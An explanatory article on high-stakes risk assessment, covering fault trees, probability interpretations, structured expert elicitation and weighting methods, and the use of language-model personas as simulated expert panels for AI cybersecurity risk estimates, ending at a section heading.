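# Automated and advisory computer systems for high-stakes risk assessment: expert inputs, assumptions and human review

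## What an automated risk assessment does and what its number means

Computer-based risk assessment uses a program to estimate how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors, hospitals for patients facing surgery, and child protection agencies for children who may be in danger at home. In many of these settings, there are too few comparable cases to estimate the risk directly from past records, so specialists supply probabilities, ratings or rules from their own knowledge.

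An automated risk assessment starts with a question, such as whether a patient will survive an operation. Experts supply inputs, and a set of rules, a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) or a mixture of the two processes them and returns a number. A person may review the number, and a decision follows. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a shorter sequence in which an analyst models reality and a decision rests on the model. It warns that if the model is grossly wrong, the decision will be too. It also distinguishes a good decision, which turned out well, from a correct one, which made sense on the information available at the time. Similarly, an estimate that a patient has a 2 percent risk of death may have been right even if the patient dies.

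A risk assessment is automated when its number leads to a decision without a person weighing it first. If the number goes to a person who makes the decision, the program is an advisory system. The same code can be used either way. EuroSCORE II, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying from heart surgery, is a good example of advisory use. Its makers drew on data from more than 22,000 patients in 43 countries. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors quote such scores to patients and families and use them to help decide whether a borderline candidate gets surgery, a catheter procedure or drugs. If a hospital set its booking software to remove every patient above 8 percent from the surgical list, the same formula would then be making automated assessments.

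### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario then gives a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of a single death both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They write, "A single number is not a big enough concept". Many of the systems in use still return a single number, usually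 the probability of one harm that the designers chose beforehand.

No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of early reactor studies said they were worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. In response, Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" and give it its own probability. The main evidence about this category is that nothing in it has happened yet, which is weak evidence when events are rare. If accidents occur at random at a constant yearly rate $\phi$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\phi T}$. Over 1,000 reactor-years, this is about 0.905 if the true rate is one in 10,000 and 0.999 if it is one in a million. An accident-free record is almost as likely at the first rate as at the second, so it barely helps to distinguish them, even though they differ a hundredfold. The probability given to "other" therefore has to rest mostly on judgement.

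An assessment is high-stakes partly because of this shortage of past cases and partly because the harm can be severe or permanent. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for infections in people on peritoneal dialysis (a treatment that uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood), shows how a wrong estimate could lead to such harm. If a model puts the risk of treatment failure at 60 percent when it is really 30, doctors may remove a catheter needlessly and end that form of dialysis for good. If it puts the risk at 20 percent when it is really 50, they may act too late.

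The people exposed to a risk often did not choose it. A family living near a reactor did not pick the design, and a child does not pick the household. This matters because, on Kaplan and Garrick's account, no risk is acceptable by itself. A rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers the same benefits with less risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore treat risk analysis as one input to a decision, alongside costs and benefits. With an advisory system, a person can weigh these case by case. With an automated assessment, someone has to weigh them in advance, usually by setting a threshold, and the people on the wrong side of the threshold may have had no say in it.

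### What a probability means

"A 10 percent risk" can mean that the harm occurs in 10 percent of similar cases, which is the frequency reading. It can also express a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is that the harm will occur in this case.

Probabilities defined as frequencies are hard to apply to single events. A coin tossed only once lands heads either 0 or 100 percent of the time, whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* also describes the reference-class problem, in which a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and frequencies alone give no single answer. The same problem arises for a surgical patient who is over seventy, diabetic and treated at a particular hospital, because each of those groups has its own death rate.

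Degrees of belief apply to one-off events, but a person can hold absurd beliefs and still obey every rule of probability. Kaplan and Garrick keep both belief and frequency, and use frequency to fix the scale for belief. If a basket holds 1,000 well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence one has in drawing number 632 or lower. Someone who gives that probability to a horse winning tomorrow is reporting the same degree of confidence. For risk work, they combine the two by treating the frequency of an accident as a fact about the world that nobody knows exactly, and the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values.

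That combination separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, such as the differing lifetimes of identical components. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as the unknown failure rate of a new technology. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, note that more research can reduce the second kind but not the first, though the line between them is not always clear in practice. For example, the sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed bent coin, if nothing suggests which side the bend favours. A hundred trial tosses would teach us a good deal about the bent coin but nothing about the fair one. The 0.5 alone does not show which coin it describes, and a risk score alone does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it.

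Whichever reading one prefers, one can check a set of probabilities for calibration, which is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 cases rated at 10 percent, about 10 should end in the harm. If the cases are independent, chance variation between 4 and 16 would be unsurprising, but 30 would mean that the ratings were too low.

A program that gave every patient the average death rate would be calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, an ability called discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every score from a calibrated program would make the probabilities wrong but leave discrimination unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. Magouliotis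 and colleagues describe a comparison on more than 220,000 heart surgery patients in which machine-learning models scored about 0.83 for discrimination against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, with no improvement in calibration. They also point out that any fixed model drifts. As surgery gets safer, a formula that fits older records tends to overstate the risk for today's low-risk patients.

The check is impractical for very rare events. Around 1970, American regulators worked with an informal goal of one in ten million for any single type of reactor accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) observes that confirming such a figure for even one type would have taken generations of operating experience.

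### Fault trees

Engineers get around part of this problem by breaking the rare event into commoner ones. A plant may never have lost its cooling, but pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records. A fault tree is a diagram that builds a system failure, the top event, out of smaller failures, the basic events, joined by AND and OR gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For two independent events, Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the arithmetic:

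$$\text{AND:}\quad P(A) \times P(B)$$

$$\text{OR:}\quad P(A) + P(B) - P(A) \times P(B)$$

The subtraction keeps the OR gate from counting twice the case where both events happen.

A cooling system might have one power supply and two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. If each pump has a 0.01 chance of being out of action when needed, and the power supply has a 0.001 chance, the AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for losing both pumps. The OR gate then gives 0.0001 + 0.001 − 0.0000001 = 0.0010999 for losing cooling. Analysts often skip the subtraction and get 0.0011. This is called the rare-event approximation, and it can only overestimate the probability.

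This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two pumps fail independently. If they came from the same faulty batch, one might fail one time in ten when the other has failed. The AND gate would then give 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the earlier figure, and the chance of losing cooling would nearly double, to about 0.002. Engineers call failures that share an origin common-cause failures. Wellock mentions a real case, in which a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

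A tree also shows where the risk comes from. Jahanian works through a safety system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. Seven combinations of failures are each just enough to disable it, and their total probability is about 4.5 in 100,000. The simultaneous failure of both valves accounts for roughly 95 percent of that, so a better sensor would barely reduce the risk. If a component has no failure record, an expert has to supply the number that the analyst enters for it.

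### Where the methods came from

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees for the American missile programme in 1961 or 1962 (accounts differ). Nuclear regulators had by then wanted accident probabilities for a decade, but had little basis for estimating them. In 1957 officials polled experts and arrived at roughly one major accident in a million reactor-years. Wellock recounts two attempts in the mid-1960s that disagreed widely. One established only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, while the other implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows from an initial mishap as each safeguard works or fails. Its draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000,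 far above the one in a million that officials expected, and the main contributors were small leaks, human error and common causes. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island that year involved weaknesses the study had identified, and its methods came back into favour. At NASA, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. According to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), that result led it to avoid numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

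Another line of work started from the words experts use. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, defined classes that a thing can belong to by degrees, so that a program could handle a term like "high" without a sharp cut-off. By 1980 Zadeh could cite uses of fuzzy sets in industrial process control and medical diagnosis. Expert systems, which chain together if-then rules obtained from specialists, appeared in the 1970s. The best known, MYCIN at Stanford University, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. Learned models take their parameters from past cases instead of from a specialist's rules, and some are now in routine use. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York run one that predicts malnutrition, which *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examines. Most recently, some researchers have begun asking large language models, which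 learn from huge quantities of text, for the probabilities they would once have sought from human experts.

Kutej and Rass sort current practice into five families of methods and find that the older, probabilistic methods still predominate. In their abstract, they say this is based on 370 publications, but their account of the search shows that this was roughly the number of candidates before screening, so the finding rests on a smaller set.

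| Family | Typical methods | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Fault trees; repeated random simulation | Chance variation, with good data | Can look more exact than the knowledge behind it |
| Evidence-based and fuzzy | Fuzzy logic; evidence theory | Vague or incomplete knowledge | Settings depend heavily on judgement and are hard to validate |
| Qualitative elicitation | Structured rounds of expert opinion; workshops | Problems with little data | Results are hard to reproduce or compare |
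| Graphical | Cause-and-consequence diagrams; risk matrices | Explaining a risk to others | Usually gives no probability |
| Hybrid | Probability combined with fuzzy ratings | Chance and ignorance together | Complex, and harder still to validate |

Kutej and Rass attribute the lead of probabilistic methods to their quantitative rigour. The mathematics is explicit, outsiders can check it, and regulators often expect a number. Kutej and Rass also warn that an exact probability can mislead when the main problem is a lack of knowledge, as it usually is in the high-stakes cases described above. A fuzzy or hybrid method would not necessarily do better in those cases. Few studies compare several methods on the same risk problem, so the choice between families of methods still rests more on argument than on measured performance.

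## How experts are asked for probabilities and how their answers are combined

When a component in a fault tree has no failure record, analysts can use expert elicitation to estimate how likely it is to fail, rather than informally asking one engineer. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for choosing several experts, asking them all the same questions, recording how unsure they are and combining their answers.

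Two procedures are common in risk work. IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", became established in ecology and is now spreading to medicine. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the other, the classical model, in the late 1980s, and nuclear safety bodies in Europe and the United States used it in the 1990s. In both, a group of experts gives numerical estimates, each with a range. In the classical model, the experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and the estimates of those who do better get more weight.

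### Asking for a number

In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) set out the steps for doctors planning trials of treatments for rare diseases. They recommend recruiting 10 to 20 experts with different backgrounds. The people most eager to take part may hold the strongest opinions, so one earlier trial team picked its experts at random. Jiang and colleagues advise at least recording why any invited experts declined.

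A question put to experts should have one answer that someone could check, if only in principle. For example, an analyst should ask "In the next 10,000 attempts to open valves of this type, how many will fail?" rather than "How reliable is this valve?" Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing an experiment that would be possible but impractical, and asking for its result. The answer to the valve question is a quantity, but an analyst can also ask for the probability of a single event, which is the form of elicitation that *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (2021) deals with.

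Experts have difficulty expressing their uncertainty about small counts as percentiles. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of an expert who thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert is asked for a number that the true count has a 5 percent chance of falling below, the lowest possible answer is zero, but that would imply a 5 percent chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. The same problem arises with rare failures, which is one reason to ask about 10,000 valve openings instead of ten.

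Analysts usually ask for three percentiles. For the valve, an expert might give 2, 10 and 60 failures as the 5th, 50th (the median) and 95th percentiles. The expert then sees a 5 percent chance of fewer than 2 failures, an even chance of more or fewer than 10, and a 5 percent chance of more than 60. The range from 2 to 60 is a 90 percent interval. If the expert gave only the median, the analyst would enter 10 failures in the fault tree with no sign that the expert thought 60 was possible.

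Many experts find percentiles unnatural, so IDEA users tend to ask instead for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. The analyst then rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 40, with a best estimate of 20 and 60 percent confidence, the analyst gets a 90 percent interval by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 1.5, which gives 5 to 50. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, chose this format because earlier experiments had found that it reduces overconfidence. They acknowledge that the expert never says whether the best estimate is a median, or how the remaining probability is split between values below the range and values above it.

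Their study also shows how discussion can help participants correct mistakes. Seventy-six participants answered 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef by email, first alone and then after seeing the anonymised answers and comments of their group. They gave their second estimates privately and did not have to agree with the group. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow at one reef. A participant who had answered 60 went back to the data during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Of the 58 participants who stayed to the end, 45 changed at least one answer. The combined group estimates almost always did better than individuals. The answers to one question, about stranded turtles, could not be checked because the authorities changed how they collected the data.

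### Averaging the answers

The easiest way to combine experts' answers is to average their 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. This method is common but can give badly misleading results. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90 percent intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging produces an interval of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own interval, even though neither expert gave that range more than a 5 percent chance.

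Averaging the probabilities avoids this. The analyst first turns each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution, usually by spreading 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the probability evenly over the four stretches that the percentiles mark off. The outer stretches end a little beyond the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave. The combined distribution is then a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear pool:

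$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of expert $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the two experts' pooled distribution puts at least 45 percent of the probability on 0 to 1 and at least 45 percent on 10 to 11, with very little in between, so a reader can see that the experts disagree.

The choice of how to combine answers matters even for someone who wants only a best estimate. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high answers can raise an average a lot, but they move the median of a pooled distribution much less, because that median is simply the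 value with half of the total probability below it.

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) compared averaged percentiles with an equally weighted pool on the reef data. The 90 percent intervals typically contained the truth 77 percent of the time with averaged percentiles and 85 percent of the time with the pool. Part of the shortfall came from two questions with answers at or near zero. After a correction for those, the figures were 76 and 90 percent. Averaged percentiles give narrower ranges, but in a safety assessment that does not make up for missing the truth too often. Jiang and colleagues still consider them a reasonable option because they are simple.

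### Cooke's classical model

An equally weighted pool treats every expert as equally good at judging uncertainty. The classical model tests this assumption with calibration questions. According to Hanea and Nane, the best questions ask experts to predict something in their own field that will soon be known, such as a vaccination figure due in an official report next month. Questions about past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The experts should not know the answers, but they should be able to give ranges that contain the answers about as often as the stated percentages imply.

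The first score, statistical accuracy, measures this. Over many questions, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th, and 5 percent above that. The analyst counts how many actually do and calculates the mismatch:

$$r = 2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

$M$ is the number of questions, $s_k$ the share of true answers in each of the four stretches, and $p_k$ the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If ten true answers split 1, 4, 4 and 1, the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If they split 3, 2, 2 and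 3, with six outside the 90 percent intervals, the score is about 0.002.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one expert's medians exactly matched four of the true values. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so if both experts were equally informative, the one with the four exact medians would get less than half the other's weight.

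An expert could earn a high accuracy score with very wide ranges, so the second score, informativeness, rewards concentrated ones. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole range of possible values:

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{u_k}$$

where $u_k$ is the fraction of the whole range that each stretch covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, and percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. An expert who answered 15, 17 and 75 would also score about 1.1 despite the wide interval, because nearly half of the probability sits between 15 and 17. The analyst averages the scores over all the calibration questions.

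Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \quad \text{if } C_i \geq \alpha, \text{ and } w_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$C_i$ is the expert's statistical accuracy, $I_i$ the average informativeness, and $\alpha$ a cut-off. By design, a cautious expert with scores of 0.83 for accuracy and 0.55 for informativeness would get more than 99 percent of the weight against an overconfident one with scores of 0.002 and 1.1. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that accuracy scores within a panel differ by several orders of magnitude and informativeness usually by less than a factor of three, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. With the cut-off, experts do best in the long run by reporting what they really believe.

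The analyst usually tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the calibration questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The others still affect the result, because their answers help set the range of possible values. In a study of melting ice sheets, the combination's accuracy score was 0.7 and would have dropped to 0.3 without one expert whose weight was zero.

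### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 studies and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of about 320 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05 on statistical accuracy. Combining the experts' answers helps a great deal. Only about 7 percent of 222 combined distributions, some with equal weights and some with performance weights, scored below 0.05. But in a Spanish study with five experts, included in Cooke's list of results, both kinds of weighting scored below 0.0001.

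Cooke and colleagues tested performance weights on 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They repeatedly set the weights using 80 percent of a study's calibration questions and scored the result on the remaining 20 percent. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. There would be about a two in ten million chance of a result at least that lopsided if the two methods were equally good.

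That comparison multiplied accuracy by informativeness, and performance weights came out ahead because they scored higher on informativeness, despite scoring lower on accuracy. On the held-out questions, performance weights averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy and equal weights 0.54. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so the loss is modest, but a study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for the test, which can reveal only the worst failures. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights roughly doubled informativeness in an earlier set of 33 studies, which corresponds to cutting the 90 percent intervals by about half. The narrower range may help someone choosing between two treatments, but a reactor regulator, who cares most about the bad end of the range, might reasonably prefer equal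 weights.

Cooke and colleagues also compared best estimates, using the average of the experts' medians as the baseline. They report that performance-weighted pools improved on it by 65 percent and equally weighted pools by 46 percent, meaning that the baseline's typical error was 1.65 and 1.46 times theirs. The pools therefore reduced error by about 39 and 32 percent. Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their distributions, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weights improved on equal weights by about 13 percent on the scale of the reported figures, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same questions used to set them.

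To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. They did this 1,000 times for every study. If the differences were only chance, the real panel's average accuracy should land in the top 5 percent of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, and Cooke reached a similar figure with 58 studies. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at answering calibration questions, but it cannot show that they would also be better at the questions the study was set up to answer.

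The statistician Robert Clemen raised an early objection in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In their 2017 review, Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against performance weights. Their example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so they earn equal weights and the combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tails result gives the first expert four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for tails drops to 0.32, and the tester then scores it on the result that was removed.

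The reply is convincing about that test, and later work with larger held-out sets mostly favours performance weights. One of the exceptions is a study labelled San Diego, where performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set them. Cooke is an author of the main favourable reviews, but the data are public, and other researchers' analyses of them have had mixed results.

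### Calibration questions for events that have never happened

Calibration questions are hard to write. Cooke recommended eight to ten in 1991, but Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 in most studies. With ten questions, an accurate expert would on average have only half a true answer fall below their 5th percentile and half above their 95th, so the test can detect only large differences. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef that new data would answer within three to six months, even though the reef has many monitoring programmes. Jiang and colleagues chose IDEA over the classical model partly because so few quantities are known for rare diseases. Cooke and colleagues consider the shortage of analysts with the necessary statistical skills an even greater obstacle.

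The method also assumes that experts who judge uncertainty well on the calibration questions will do so on the real ones. This is plausible when the questions are similar, such as those about Salmonella cases in one province and in the next, but less certain when they differ more. For a parasite that had just appeared in a new species of oyster, analysts had to use calibration questions about other pairs of parasites and oysters. Hanea and Nane say researchers do not yet know how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring fields. They cite a couple of studies in which people who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other, a skill that analysts need to estimate common-cause failures.

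For an unprecedented event, there may be no neighbouring questions on which to score experts. Experts disagree enormously about the risk of human extinction, for example, and there are no past cases to test them on. An analyst could test them on shorter-term forecasts, but good results would show only that they can judge short-term uncertainty. The same limit applies to a language model used as an expert, which an analyst can also score with the classical model.

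### Weighting by seniority

Analysts who use fuzzy methods often weight experts without testing them. They award each expert points for job title, years of service, education and sometimes age, then divide that expert's points by the panel's total, as in a study of maternal care described later. In a panel of two, an older manager with a doctorate might get 17 points and a young technician 8, for weights of 0.68 and 0.32. The procedure takes little effort, looks objective and fits people's expectation that more experienced experts will perform better. In three of the workshops described in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), participants' years of experience had a correlation of about 0.5 with how well their peers expected them to perform.

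Jiang and colleagues cite research by the ecologist Mark Burgman and others in which years of experience and publication records poorly predicted experts' accuracy. In the reef study, some individuals did better than their groups, but Hemming and colleagues could not have identified them from their experience, peer recommendations or self-ratings. No other professional or demographic detail made a clear difference either.

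Specialists can be too optimistic about studies in their own area. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) compared forecasts about studies in the forecasters' own area with forecasts about other cancer studies. In their own area, 63 percent of forecasts gave the study at least a 75 percent chance of being reproduced, compared with 51 percent elsewhere. The average error score was also slightly worse in their own area, at 0.61 against 0.52, though that difference could be due to chance.

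None of these studies tested plant engineers or a points formula. Credentials are useful for deciding whom to invite, since people who have never worked with a valve should not estimate its failure rate. There is much less support for using credentials to weight the answers of people who all know the subject, such as counting a manager's answer twice as much as a technician's. If calibration questions are impractical, weighting the experts equally is better supported than weighting them by credentials.

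## Language models used in place of human experts

Expert elicitation depends on experts having the time to take part. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to participate. A single scenario could require each expert to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

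Some analysts now use language models for this work. A language model can supply the probabilities, write the rules or causal links that make up a risk model, or interview human experts and summarise their answers. Researchers have tested how well language models supply probabilities much more than they have tested the other two uses.

### SaferAI's method

The cybersecurity study came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six-step method for estimating how much extra harm people could do with an AI system's help.

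The analysts first choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which they cut to nine. In the second step, they split each scenario into the number of attackers ($N$), the attempts each makes per year ($A$), the probability that an attempt succeeds ($P$) and the damage from each success ($D$):

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

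If 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $20 million a year. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage of the attack, such as breaking in and avoiding detection.

The third step is to estimate these values for a world without useful AI, from incident records, case studies and expert review. To test the review, SaferAI gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three.

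The fourth step is to choose a measure of AI ability. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. In the fifth step, a panel estimates how each value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and repeats this for about five levels of difficulty.

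Finally, a computer fits a curve to each expert's best estimate and range. It draws random values from one expert's curves at a time, multiplies them and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of the expected yearly loss. The spread of this distribution shows how uncertain the average is, not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably understates the risk when a few catastrophic attacks cause most of the damage.

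### Five simulated experts against nine real ones

SaferAI's human panel covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's. The analysts had a language model generate personas of imaginary experts, including one who specialised in breaking into corporate networks with a "strong emphasis on operational security and stealth". They then gave five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 one persona each. Each copy analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked it for overconfidence and gave a final estimate. A second round made little difference in early trials, so SaferAI used only one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

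Both panels made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues report that the models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the models' estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent. Multiplying the quantities together compounds these gaps. If a panel put all three quantities 70 percent lower, its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human total, even with identical probabilities. In the full simulation, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the models'.

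Murray and colleagues describe the models as more conservative, but the models estimated less risk than the human experts did, and in safety engineering a conservative estimate errs towards too much risk. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. One human expert apparently ignored the starting value for risk without AI and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The models sometimes estimated less risk when the AI could solve a harder task, although the instructions specified that it could solve all the easier ones too.

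The models also gave narrower ranges, which can distort the total. For quantities, SaferAI used a curve with this mean:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Here $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. If these values are $1 million, $2 million and $20 million for the damage from an attack without AI, the mean is about $4.8 million. If a model then raises the most likely value by 10 percent, to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $2.2 million. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why current AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. The other reason was that the models predicted AI tools would hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

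### Why ten personas are not ten experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each model played five personas, and a model also summarised the panel's answers between rounds. One question was about the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The human experts worked from $550,000, as SaferAI intended. In each model panel, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

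Most of the personas, across two companies' models, read the question in the same unintended way. The wording was ambiguous, so the mistake was understandable, but a malware specialist and a compliance officer might be expected to read an ambiguous question differently. After the summary described one expert's estimate as notably higher, the only Claude persona with the intended reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's initial estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000.

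Averaging only removes errors that differ between estimates. If each of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten independent experts, the correlation $r$ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.1 times that of a single estimate. With ten personas and an $r$ of 0.8, it falls only to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 times, and adding more personas cannot bring it below 0.8. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks by about 9 percent with the ten personas, compared with about 68 percent with the experts. At this correlation, ten personas reduce the variance as much as about 1.2 independent experts would.

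The panel's average would also appear far more precise than it is. Differences between the personas reflect only the error they do not share, which is 20% of the variance in this example. An analyst who treated the ten estimates as independent would calculate a typical error of about 0.14σ for their average, when the actual figure is about 0.91σ.

The value of 0.8 is illustrative, and human experts who read the same reports also share errors. But there is good evidence that personas add little variety. In the first round, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the models saw the summary, the figures were 0.5 and 4.4. In an earlier cybersecurity study, replacing the specialists with five identical general forecasters changed the average estimates by only 2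 to 3 points. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, also found little or no gain from multiple personas and recommends combining models from different developers.

Using several developers' models also shows where they disagree. These are the final medians for the most capable AI in the ransomware study:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
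|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

One model panel's estimates imply almost 19 times as many attacks as the other's. SaferAI's panel, which used a different Claude model, gave lower quantities than the human experts, while this one gave much higher quantities. An analyst therefore could not correct for the bias with a fixed factor. An analyst who had used only one of these models would have seen five personas roughly agree, with no sign of the problem.

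### How well models forecast

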